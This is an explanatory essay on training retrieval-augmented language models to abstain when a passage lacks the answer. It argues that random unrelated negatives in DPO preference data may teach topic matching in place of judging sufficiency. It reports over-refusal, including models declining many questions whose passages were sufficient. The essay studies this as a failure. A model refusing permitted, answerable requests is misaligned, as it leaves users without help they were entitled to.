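# Easy negatives in preference data and what they teach models about when to abstain

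## What abstention training data contains and when a context is sufficient

Many question-answering systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component fetches passages from a document collection and a large language model answers the user's question from those passages. The text that accompanies the question is called the context. When the context does not contain the answer, developers generally want the model to say that it cannot answer rather than guess.

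Instructing models to abstain works poorly. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) told twelve open models, from 135 million to 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" whenever the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0 and 99.3 percent of the questions whose documents were insufficient, and they declined up to 29.7 percent of the questions whose documents were sufficient. Developers therefore train models to abstain, using examples of questions to answer and questions to decline. An example of declining needs a context without the answer, and the easiest way to get one is to take a passage about something else. It is not obvious what a model learns from examples made that way.

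An invented case makes the distinctions easier to follow. The question is "When did the Harlow bridge open to rail traffic?" The bridge and all three contexts are made up:

- **Sufficient context:** "The Harlow bridge opened to road traffic in 1931 and to rail traffic in 1934."
- **Mismatched context:** "A bread oven with a thick brick floor stays hot for hours after the fire goes out."
- **Near-miss context:** "The Harlow bridge opened to road traffic in 1931. J. Pell designed its rail deck."

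A mismatched context is unrelated to the question, and dataset builders usually draw it at random. A near-miss context is on the question's topic but lacks information needed to answer it. A training example with either kind of context is a negative, which means the right response is to abstain. A negative is easier the more readily a model can tell it apart from answerable examples.

### Abstention from a given context

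*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao et al., 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention broadly as refusal to answer a query and considers grounds for it in the query, the model's knowledge and human values. In the narrower case of abstention from a given context, the model declines because the context does not support an answer. Models say much the same thing in other situations, but those situations call for different training data.

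One reason to abstain is that the model does not know the fact. Suppose a model's weights hold the date 1934. With no context, it should answer the Harlow question. With the passage about bread ovens and an instruction to use nothing else, it should abstain. The abstention data for *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open-source models, covers the no-context situation. Its builders turn passages into standalone factoid questions to train both recall and the judgment of when to abstain. Chen and colleagues argue that this general kind of training, which rewards a model according to the outcome of its answers, teaches the model the limits of its own knowledge regardless of the passages in the prompt. They offer some indirect evidence from a dataset of fabricated news, where no model could know the answers beforehand. Four methods that judged the evidence through a generated answer ranked sufficient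 evidence above insufficient evidence 50.3 to 52.0 percent of the time, against 50 percent for chance. A scorer that read only the question and the evidence reached 77.3 percent.

A question may also have no answer anywhere. Nobody can say when the last train will cross the Harlow bridge, whatever passage comes with the question. The literature often groups such questions with those that only lack context. *Abstain-R1* (2026) counts a query as unanswerable if it is clear but lacks a "uniquely solvable or reliably inferable answer given the provided information", a definition that covers both. The grading instructions in *AbstentionBench* (2025), a benchmark of questions that models should decline, likewise put unknown answers and answers outside the model's knowledge in one category. The difference matters for training data because the right response to a question with no answer doesn't depend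 on the passage. The Harlow question whose answer is "1934" calls for that answer if the passage supplies it and for abstention if it doesn't.

Refusing a harmful request falls under what Wen and colleagues call human values. The reason to decline is the request's content, and adding a passage to the context would not change that.

### When a context is sufficient

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the most widely used definition. A question Q with context C has sufficient context if and only if some answer A′ is "a plausible answer to the question Q given the information in C". "Plausible" means that A′ could be an answer to that question at all, so a question about a birthplace needs a location. A context is insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory, or if the question requires specialist knowledge that the context does not supply.

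For harder cases, Joren and colleagues add that a reader may combine several facts from the context but may not invent a link between them. "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not give Bob's birthplace unless the context adds that all of her children were born there. The Harlow near-miss is insufficient under the same rule, because 1931 is the right type of answer but nothing in the passage connects it to trains. A context is also insufficient if it leaves an ambiguity that affects the answer. "Ali lives in Paris" does not settle which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas, but adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille does.

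Sufficiency differs from relevance, which requires only that a passage bear on the question. The near-miss passage about the Harlow bridge is highly relevant but insufficient. *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (2026) borrows the distinction from the law of evidence, where relevance applies to a single exhibit and sufficiency to the whole record. In its example, the question is how many days an ordered camera part took to arrive. A note that the order went out on February 5 is relevant, as are other notes about photography, but the record cannot support "five days" until it also contains the arrival on February 10. A system that grades passages one at a time for relevance can therefore approve them all and still end up with an insufficient context.

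Sufficiency also doesn't depend on whether the model's answer is correct. A context that misprinted the railway's date as 1943 would still be sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition, since a reader could answer from it. They chose this definition because a system in use has no answer key to check against. In their experiments, leading models of 2024 correctly answered 35 to 62 percent of questions even when the context was insufficient, partly from memory and partly by luck on yes-or-no questions and others with few options.

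In *Correct Answers from Insufficient Histories*, Xue, Yang and colleagues (2026) rule out memory by generating new logs of device operations. They cut the logs short and asked about such things as a device's final state. For each of 203 shortened logs, they could prove that the visible text did not determine the answer. Qwen3-32B abstained in only 7 cases. In 87 others, it gave the answer that matched the full log, which would be marked correct if only answers were scored.

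Their proof rests on a stricter definition than Joren and colleagues'. Write $\mathcal{W}(C)$ for the set of complete histories that obey the published rules and would leave exactly the visible context C, and $f(H', q)$ for the answer that a history $H'$ gives to question $q$. The context is sufficient exactly when

$$\left|\{\, f(H', q) : H' \in \mathcal{W}(C) \,\}\right| = 1,$$

that is, when every history compatible with the text gives the same answer. To show that a context is insufficient, it is enough to produce two compatible histories with different answers. The Harlow near-miss fails at once: trains might have started in 1934 or in 1952, and the passage would read the same.

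But the strict test rejects many ordinary passages that a sensible reader would accept. Ali could live in Paris, Texas, and have taken the train to Marseille on holiday. Joren and colleagues accept "almost certain" in that case, although it fails the strict test. Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Knowing What's Missing*, conclude that sufficiency lies on a spectrum from literal matching to pragmatic inference, and they treat strictness as adjustable. In one of their examples, the question is how much Metallica earned from its 2004 tour. The passage reports that the band's earnings that year rose to $43.1 million thanks to the tour, and the dataset labels it "sufficient". In one run, a model's output included the fair objection that the figure covers all of the year's earnings, not just those from the tour. Disputes like this arise only when a passage comes close to answering the question. The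 passage about bread ovens is insufficient for the Harlow question under any of these definitions.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

Abstention training commonly uses preference pairs, each containing two responses to the same question and context, one marked chosen and the other rejected. For the Harlow question with its sufficient context, the chosen response is "1934" and the rejected one is "The context is not sufficient to answer." With the bread-oven passage as the context, the labels are swapped.

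Maniyar, Singh and Reddy (2026), in *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization*, built their training set this way. They used each of 1,918 questions about Australian law twice, once with its own passage and once with a random passage from an unrelated document. Both times, the two responses were the correct answer and a fixed abstention sentence. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, chose pairs from responses that four models had written. In their example of abstention, the question is what sentence the accused received, the chosen response is that the context is insufficient, and the rejected response is five years' imprisonment.

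Builders include both pairs that favor abstaining and pairs that favor answering, because a model could satisfy the first kind alone by never answering. Over-refusal, or abstaining when the context is sufficient, is already common before training. The one-billion-parameter Llama model that Maniyar and colleagues started from declined 53.2 percent of the questions that came with the right passage. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) balances its pairs in the same way for software tool use, with some that favor declining when the needed tool is missing and others that favor calling it when it is there.

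The training method in most of this work is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced. Its loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)\big)\big],$$

where

$$\Delta_w=\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x),\qquad \Delta_l=\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x).$$

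Each $\Delta$ is positive if training has made that response more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if training has made it less probable. The other symbols mean the following:

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $x$ is the prompt, which in abstention training contains both the question and the context.
- $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one (the letters stand for "win" and "lose").
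- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to response $y$ after prompt $x$.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before DPO began.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the method holds the model near the reference.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

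The formula comes from an older procedure, in which developers first fit a separate reward model to human preferences and then train the language model to earn a high reward without straying far from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known best solution to that second step,

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $r$ is the reward and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. A standard model of preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. Both responses follow the same prompt, so the awkward term $Z(x)$ cancels, and the expression inside the loss is what remains. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out,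 the separate reward model drops out and the reference model carries the constraint against drifting.

At the start of training, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are both zero and the loss on every pair is $-\log\tfrac12$, or about 0.69. For the Harlow question with the bread-oven passage and $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls to about 0.44 if training makes the abstention twenty times as probable as under the reference and "1934" one twentieth as probable.

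The loss has no term for whether the context is sufficient. Each term compares two responses to the same prompt, never the same question across two contexts. The builder's judgment of the context affects the loss only through which response the builder labels $y_w$. Any rule that ranks the two responses correctly on the training pairs will lower the loss, even if it isn't the rule the builder intended.

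### Why builders use mismatched contexts

Negatives can be made from random passages without annotators or a further model. In an early example, *DisentQA* (Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) took 85,540 training questions that had suitable passages and created 85,540 negatives by pairing each question with a randomly sampled passage. The paper briefly justifies the "unanswerable" label on the grounds that nobody would expect a random passage to contain what the original answer requires.

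That expectation is sound. If five passages in a collection of a million give the date of the Harlow railway, a random draw will pick one of them about once in 200,000 tries. Random sampling requires more care in small specialist collections. Franzone and colleagues worked with 4,876 passages from a single manual of criminal law, and when they sampled distractors they excluded everything from the same numbered part of the manual as the supporting passage, in case a neighbouring passage also contained the evidence.

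Near-miss contexts are more likely to be mislabeled, because the passages closest to a question are also the most likely to answer it. When one does, the example is a false negative, labeled "insufficient" although its context supports an answer. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) had people check 250 near-miss examples for scientific fact-checking, after a filter meant to keep only insufficient evidence. The checkers found 10.8 percent unusable, because the evidence settled the claim or because the example was ambiguous or invalid. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) mentions a benchmark task marked unanswerable for which 27 systems retrieved relevant passages. A builder who wants clean labels on a small budget therefore has good reason to prefer unrelated contexts.

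These labels may teach a model the wrong rule. In pairs like Maniyar and colleagues', the question and the two responses stay the same and only the context changes, so a model must use the context to order both pairs correctly. It could learn to judge whether the context is sufficient. It could also learn the topic-match rule, which is to answer if the context is about the question's topic and abstain if it is not.

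| Context for the Harlow question | Right response | Response under the topic-match rule |
|---|---|---|
| Road opening 1931, rail opening 1934 | Answer "1934" | Answer |
| Bread ovens | Abstain | Abstain |
| Road opening 1931, designer of the rail deck | Abstain | Answer, perhaps "1931" |

Training pairs built from sufficient and mismatched contexts fill only the first two rows, where the rules agree, so they leave open which rule a model learns. Qiu and colleagues raise the same problem for fact-checking, where an off-topic passage and a closely related but inconclusive one can get the same "not enough information" label. The usual test cannot show which rule the model learned. After DPO, Maniyar and colleagues' model abstained on 99.3 percent of random passages and 1.5 percent of correct ones. A model that had learned only to check the topic could have produced both figures, because their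 test set, like their training set, used random passages as negatives.

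## Why mismatched contexts can teach topic matching

An example with two yes-or-no features shows how the mix of negatives can favor the topic-match rule. Let $T=1$ if the context is about the question's topic and $S=1$ if the context is sufficient, with each feature 0 otherwise. Half of the training examples are answerable, with $T=1$ and $S=1$. Of the unanswerable half, a share $h$ are near-misses, with $T=1$ and $S=0$, and the rest are mismatched, with $T=0$ and $S=0$. At $h=0.05$, 1,000 training examples contain 500 answerable ones, 25 near-misses and 475 mismatched ones.

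The intended rule is to answer when $S=1$, while the topic-match rule is to answer when $T=1$. The topic-match rule is wrong only on near-misses, so its accuracy on the data is $1-h/2$. At $h=0.05$, its accuracy is 97.5 percent, even though a model following it never abstains on a near-miss. The model would get the same score on a test set with the same mix, and most builders would consider that a good result.

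Training responds to log loss rather than accuracy. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a predictor gives to the correct label. Take the best predictor that can see only $T$. When $T=0$ it can be certain that the example is unanswerable, and its loss is zero. When $T=1$ it faces answerable examples and near-misses in the ratio 1 to $h$, so the best it can do is to call the example answerable with probability $1/(1+h)$. Its average loss is

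$$L_T(h)=\frac{1+h}{2}\,H\!\left(\frac{1}{1+h}\right),\qquad H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

The factor $(1+h)/2$ is the share of examples with $T=1$, and $H$ is the binary entropy, measured in nats (units of the natural logarithm).

| Share of near-misses among negatives, $h$ | Accuracy of the topic-match rule | Lowest log loss from $T$ alone (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.05 | 97.5% | 0.10 |
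| 0.2 | 90% | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.48 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.69 |

A predictor that uses $S$ can bring the loss to zero at any $h$, so the last column is also the most a model can gain by learning sufficiency on top of topic. At $h=0$ the gain is zero, and a larger dataset of the same kind would not change that. At $h=0.05$ the gain is small because topic alone removes more than 85 percent of the loss from random guessing.

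### What each preference pair contributes

The same arithmetic applies to DPO when every pair contains one answer and one abstention. For a given prompt, let $u$ be $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model, minus the same quantity for the abstention. The DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(u)$ if the answer is chosen and $-\log\sigma(-u)$ if the abstention is chosen. This is the log loss of a classifier that assigns probability $\sigma(u)$ to the context being sufficient.

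The gradient of the loss shows how strongly each pair changes the model. Write $m=\beta(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)$ for the margin by which the model favors the chosen response. Rafailov and colleagues derive

$$\nabla_\theta L=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The bracketed difference directs the update to make the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less so. The pair's weight, $\sigma(-m)$, is 0.5 at the start of training, when $m=0$, and falls to 0.0067 at $m=5$. Rafailov and colleagues report that the language model can degenerate without this weight.

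Suppose a model has trained on sufficient and mismatched contexts until every margin is 5. It is then given a near-miss and, because the context is on topic, favors the answer just as strongly. That pair has a margin of $-5$ and a weight of 0.993, about 148 times the weight of an easy pair. A thousand more easy pairs would have a combined weight of 6.7, about the same as seven such near-misses. The bracketed term also varies in size, so the weights are only a rough guide, but more easy pairs add very little at that stage.

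How soon training reaches that stage depends on $\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$, a margin of 5 requires $\Delta_w-\Delta_l$ to reach 50. After the twentyfold changes in the earlier Harlow example, the margin is only 0.6 and the weight is still 0.35. Easy pairs can also teach something useful early, because untrained models often fail on easy cases. Yin and colleagues gave models a tool irrelevant to the request, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model used that tool or invented another in 99.7 percent of cases. Mismatched examples could correct such mistakes whichever of the two rules the model learned.

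Near-misses have a different effect if they are in the data throughout. At $h=0.05$, a predictor that uses only $T$ settles at $u=\log 20\approx 3.0$ for on-topic contexts. Each of the 500 answerable pairs then has a weight of 0.048 and each of the 25 near-misses has a weight of 0.952, so each group totals 23.8. The two groups push in opposite directions on anything that depends only on topic, so those pushes cancel, but they don't cancel for a feature that differs between the groups. Sufficiency is such a feature, and so is any accidental mark that the builder left on the near-misses.

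A builder can also make a pair harder by rewriting the rejected response, but this does not remove the shortcut. With the bread-oven passage, the plain rejected response to the Harlow question is "1934". A subtler one would be "The passage doesn't give a date, but trains probably started in the early 1930s." The subtler response may be harder for the model to rank below an abstention, and the pair may keep a high weight for longer. But the passage is still about bread ovens, so the topic-match rule still picks the right response. The rule fails only if the builder changes the context, for example by replacing the bread-oven passage with the one about the designer of the rail deck.

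Selecting pairs by difficulty can miss this distinction. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) chooses training pairs by the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards, which is the margin $m$. A small gap may come from the context or from the wording of the responses. Keeping only small-gap pairs could therefore produce a difficult dataset in which $h$ is still zero.

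A separate reward model would not help by itself either, because its usual loss has the same form as DPO's and the topic-match rule fits the same pairs, though it might generalize somewhat better from them. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) compared the two approaches on models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and found that DPO's implicit reward consistently did worse than an explicitly trained reward model. It studied general human preferences in tasks such as chat and summarization, so it is only indirect evidence about abstention.

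### Which rule wins when both fit

At $h=0$ the loss is the same for both rules, so something else must determine which one the model learns. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a three-layer network trained to tell stars from moons. Every training star was at the top right or bottom left of its picture, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit those pictures: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers changed the positions, which showed that it had learned location.

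Testing on random passages is like testing on new pictures with the old layout, and testing on near-misses is like testing on pictures with changed positions. Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" only for rules that succeed on data from the training distribution and fail on other distributions. They also note that a convolutional network could not have learned the location shortcut, because it handles all parts of a picture alike. The rule a model learns therefore depends on the model as well as the data.

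One proposal is that networks learn the simplest rule that works. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes with it. In its main image experiment, each image in one class joined a handwritten zero to a photograph of a car, and each image in the other joined a handwritten one to a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks trained on these images reached 100 percent accuracy by relying only on the digit. Randomly swapping the vehicle photographs had no effect on their predictions, while swapping the digits scrambled them. One of the networks reached 95.4 percent when trained on the vehicle photographs without the digits, so the vehicles were learnable too.

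Their result for an imperfect simple feature matters more for builders who plan to add a few near-misses. In a synthetic dataset, the simple feature could predict 95 percent of labels, and each of several complex features could predict all of them. Networks trained on the complex features alone reached 100 percent test accuracy. When the simple feature was present, networks relied only on it and scored 94.0 to 94.9 percent. In the two-feature model, topic match predicts the correct label for 95 percent of examples at $h=0.1$, so on this evidence, making a tenth of the negatives near-misses might not be enough to stop a model from relying on topic match.

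The comparison is inexact because Shah and colleagues' simple feature was weak on the examples it could not classify, whereas a near-miss matches the topic fully. Their networks also fitted 98.4 to 99.9 percent of the training data, which suggests that they memorized many of the examples that the simple feature got wrong. A model could likewise memorize a small set of near-misses. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later gave a more general proof for small networks and found that models trained on real photographs also depended on a few directions of the input.

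Gradient starvation is a possible mechanism. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, developed the theory for log loss. Once a network classifies an example correctly by a quickly learned feature, the example contributes little to the gradient, and slower features lose the signal they need. This is the same shrinking weight $\sigma(-m)$ as in DPO. Formally, if $s_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the training data and $z_j^*$ is the trained network's response to feature $j$, then $i$ starves $j$ when

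$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)}<0.$$

Pezeshki and colleagues prove that strengthening the stronger of two features makes a network respond less to the weaker one when the network behaves almost linearly in its parameters and the two features overlap across examples.

Their simplest demonstration used points in a plane arranged as two interlocking crescents. A network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers moved the classes slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimizer did not restore the curved boundary.

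They also trained a network on 162,000 photographs of celebrities to tell blond hair from dark. Blond men made up 0.85 percent of the photographs, so gender was a good but imperfect cue. Accuracy was 94.6 percent on average but 40.4 percent on the worst group. A penalty on large outputs, which keeps examples from losing their weight so quickly, raised worst-group accuracy to 83.2 percent and lowered the average to 91.6 percent. The rare group is comparable to near-misses at $h=0.017$, and the result suggests that changing the loss can make better use of near-misses. But the penalty needs some of these examples in the data. At $h=0$, it might lead a model to learn sufficiency as well as topic, but the data would not show which to follow when they disagree.

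Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate a feature's predictivity from its availability, which the earlier work tended to mix. Predictivity is how often the feature gives the right training label, and availability is how easily the network can extract it from the input. In their main experiment, each input encoded two hidden features. The core feature predicted 90 percent of labels. The shortcut feature predicted fewer, but the researchers could make it more available by scaling it up. When the shortcut predicted 85 percent of labels and was scaled to 64 times the strength of the core feature, networks relied on it more than an optimal classifier would. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and slight in linear ones.

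For a wide two-layer network with a common type of nonlinear unit (ReLU), Hermann and colleagues derive the trade-off under several approximations. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $a_i\mu_i$. Here $a_i$ is the feature's availability, and $\mu_i$ rises with its predictivity $\rho_i$ according to

$$\rho_i=\tfrac12\big(1+\operatorname{erf}(\mu_i/\sqrt2)\big),$$

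where erf is the error function of the normal distribution. If two features are equally predictive, as topic match and sufficiency are at $h=0$, the more available one always has the advantage.

The formula also gives a rough idea of the effect of near-misses. Suppose the network's reading of sufficiency predicts 99 percent of labels ($\mu\approx2.33$). At $h=0.05$, topic match predicts 97.5 percent ($\mu\approx1.96$) and has the advantage if it is more than about 1.2 times as available as sufficiency. At $h=0.5$, it predicts 75 percent ($\mu\approx0.67$) and has to be about 3.4 times as available. These figures show why the share of near-misses a builder needs would depend on how much easier topic is to extract than sufficiency, but they are not estimates for a large language model, which is neither shallow nor restricted to two features.

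Topic match is probably easier to judge than sufficiency. The question about the Harlow bridge and any passage about it share the words "Harlow" and "bridge", and the bread-oven passage contains neither. To judge sufficiency, a model has to work out what information the question requires and check whether the passage gives a date for the start of rail traffic. Researchers could measure this difference in difficulty. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) extends the measures of predictivity and availability to realistic datasets. It scores a feature's availability by how well the feature lines up with the patterns that a network learns fastest. These patterns can be computed from the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one example changes the output on another.

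### The precedent of next-sentence prediction

Language-model researchers have already run a close parallel to this experiment, in which random negatives turned a task about how sentences connect into one about topic. Google's language model BERT was trained to fill in hidden words and, at the same time, to tell whether two segments of text were consecutive, a task called next-sentence prediction. *Leveraging Natural Supervision for Language Representation Learning and Generation* (Chen, 2022) explains that the second of two consecutive segments had a 50 percent chance of being replaced with a segment from another document. The designers hoped that the task would teach relations between sentences, which matter for problems such as deciding whether one statement follows from another.

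Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALBERT*, argued that next-sentence prediction mixed up topic and coherence. A segment from another document usually has a different topic, and it also fails to continue the text coherently. Topic is easier to learn, and a model already picks up much of it from filling in hidden words. They therefore introduced sentence-order prediction, which kept two consecutive segments as the positive examples but used the same two segments in reverse order as the negatives. Both kinds of example now had the same topic, so topic could not predict the label.

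They pretrained three versions of a 12-million-parameter model that were alike except for the sentence task, and tested each version on both tasks.

| Sentence task during pretraining | Accuracy on next-sentence prediction | Accuracy on sentence order | Average on other language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 53.3% | 79.0 |
| Next-sentence prediction | 90.5% | 52.0% | 79.2 |
| Sentence order | 78.9% | 86.5% | 80.1 |

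The model trained with random negatives scored 90.5 percent on its own task but no better than guessing on sentence order. Lan and colleagues concluded that it had learned only to detect a change of topic. This is the most likely explanation, but a model that had learned to recognize neighboring text regardless of order would also score about 50 percent, because two segments in reverse order are still neighbors. Distant segments from the same document would have been more like near-miss contexts, since they share a topic but do not follow one another.

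Training on sentence order transferred much better to next-sentence prediction than the reverse. The model trained on sentence order reached 78.9 percent on next-sentence prediction without training on any pairs from different documents, 11.6 points below the model trained on such pairs. In the two-feature model, training at $h=1$ teaches sufficiency, so it should also handle mismatched contexts, but the ALBERT result is a reason to keep some mismatched examples in the mix.

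It is less certain whether the harder task also makes a better general-purpose model. ALBERT's average on other tasks rose by about one point. But *Trained on 100 million words and still in shape* (Samuel, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2023) found no such benefit for BERT-like models pretrained on the British National Corpus. Average scores on four standard language tasks were 88.2 without a sentence task, 88.6 with random negatives and 88.3 with sentence order, differences about as small as the variation between runs. On a test of grammar, the sentence-order model scored about a point lower than the other two. This disagreement about general benefits doesn't affect the cross-task accuracies, which are the part of the precedent relevant to abstention.

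A training task can also use both kinds of negative. In *Pretraining with Contrastive Sentence Objectives Improves Discourse Performance of Language Models*, Iter, Guu and colleagues (2020) trained a model to pick out the text a given number of sentences away from a starting sentence. The candidates included both neighboring and random sentences, so the model could rule out some of them by topic, but not all. The model improved on the previous best results by an average of 4 percentage points across seven tests of text coherence. The comparison was with other published models, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the neighboring sentences.

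### Whether a pretrained model already knows the difference

The strongest reason to doubt that abstention training will repeat this history is that it starts with a more capable model. ALBERT learned its sentence task while it was first learning language. The models that developers now train to abstain have already read vast amounts of text and can answer difficult questions about a passage. They may well already represent whether a passage is sufficient to answer a question, in which case easy pairs would only need to connect that judgment to the abstention sentence. The prompt could help, since it often tells the model to abstain when the passage does not contain the answer, and following that instruction requires judging sufficiency rather than topic.

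The two-feature model doesn't rule this out. Both rules fit the data at $h=0$, and pretraining might have made sufficiency the more available one. Most experiments on simplicity bias use networks that start from random weights, so they can't show whether it did.

A model can represent one feature well and still rely on another. *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) notes that earlier work found simplicity bias even in networks initialized from pretrained models that could capture complex features. The paper's explanation is that the network's internal features contain many copies of the simple feature. The final layer spreads its reliance across all the copies, so the simple feature dominates in total.

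A small calculation shows how this could happen with abstention. Suppose a model has ten internal features, nine that encode topic match and one that encodes sufficiency, each equal to $+1$ for yes and $-1$ for no. On sufficient and mismatched contexts, all ten have the same value. The linear classifier that separates these examples with the smallest weights gives each feature a weight of 0.1. On a near-miss, the nine topic-match features contribute $+0.9$ and the sufficiency feature contributes $-0.1$. The total is $+0.8$, so the model answers even though one of its features indicates that the context is insufficient.

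Hermann and colleagues found a related effect in image models that were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and then trained to classify birds. Despite the pretraining, the models still used the background as a shortcut, and making the background less available changed how much they used it. I would not give the comparison much weight, because a bird classifier isn't instructed to look at the bird and has far less general ability than a current language model.

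A clear test would be to train a capable language model only on sufficient and mismatched contexts, then compare how often it abstains on near-misses and on sufficient contexts about the same subjects, before and after training. If it abstained on many more near-misses and still answered from the sufficient contexts, the easy data would have led it to judge sufficiency. If it abstained more only on mismatched contexts, the topic-match rule would be the better explanation. If it abstained more on both near-misses and sufficient contexts, training would only have made it more reluctant to answer. Evidence that the model's hidden states encode sufficiency would not be enough to decide between these explanations, because the nine-to-one model's hidden states encode it too, and that model still answers the near-miss.

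## Experiments that train on one kind of insufficient context and test on another

*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) includes an early comparison of different negatives. It introduced SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia paragraphs. SQuAD 1.1 had contained only answerable questions. SQuAD 2.0 added 53,775 unanswerable questions that crowdworkers had written to look answerable, so each paragraph was a near-miss context for the new questions about it.

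The researchers also tried two automatic ways of making negatives. One paired a question with another paragraph from the same article, chosen by TF-IDF, a measure of shared words that gives rare words more weight. The other edited answerable questions by rule, such as replacing a name or number with a similar one. The best of three systems scored 83.0 F1 with the TF-IDF negatives, 89.6 with the rule-made ones and 67.6 with the human-written ones. F1 here runs from 0 to 100 and measures the word overlap between the system's answer and the correct one, with full marks for abstaining on an unanswerable question.

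These scores show only that the human-written dataset was harder, not that easy negatives teach the wrong rule, because for each score the system was trained and tested on the same kind of negative. Nobody tested the system that scored 89.6 on rule-made questions with the human-written ones, whereas Lan and colleagues tested each of their models on both sentence tasks.

### Random passages in training, related passages in testing

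The most direct test for question answering used the random pairings of questions and passages from *DisentQA*, plus the same questions with their proper passages and with no passage. The target output was "unanswerable" when the passage was random or missing. Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues regarded this part of their work as a proof of concept and conceded that it was simplistic.

Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva (2024), in *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering*, trained two sizes of Google's T5 language model on these data. They then had ChatGPT write two new kinds of insufficient passage for the test questions, one that discussed the question without giving the answer and one that mentioned the answer in an unrelated setting. For a question asking which actor plays King Joffrey, the first passage praised the actor's performance in *Game of Thrones*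 without naming him. The second described Jack Gleeson, who played the part, walking through Dublin and going home to paint.

The table gives the percentage of each kind of passage on which the models abstained. Abstaining was always the right response.

| Model | Negatives in training | Random passage | Related to the question | Mentions the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XL | Random and empty | 98.0 | 1.1 | 68.1 |
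| T5-XL | The same plus SQuAD 2.0 | 98.3 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| T5-Large | Random and empty | 98.3 | 0.8 | 78.2 |
| T5-Large | The same plus SQuAD 2.0 | 98.5 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

Both models abstained on nearly all the random passages and almost none of the related ones, as a model following the topic-match rule would. The results on passages that mention the answer fit the rule less well. For example, a description of Jack Gleeson painting isn't about who plays King Joffrey, so a model that checked only the topic should have abstained. T5-XL answered on about three in ten passages of this kind. Abdumalikov and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned many of the answers and tended to give them when the passage mentioned them.

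The researchers tested this with passages that discussed the question and then the answer without connecting the two. T5-XL abstained on 0.4 percent of them. It extracted the correct answer from 70.7 percent, extracted something else from 2.4 percent, and for 26.5 percent gave an answer that was not in the passage. When the researchers replaced the correct answer with a different name or number, the model extracted the replacement from 60.2 percent of the passages. The ten-point drop suggests that memory plays some part, but the model usually took whatever suitable item was in the passage.

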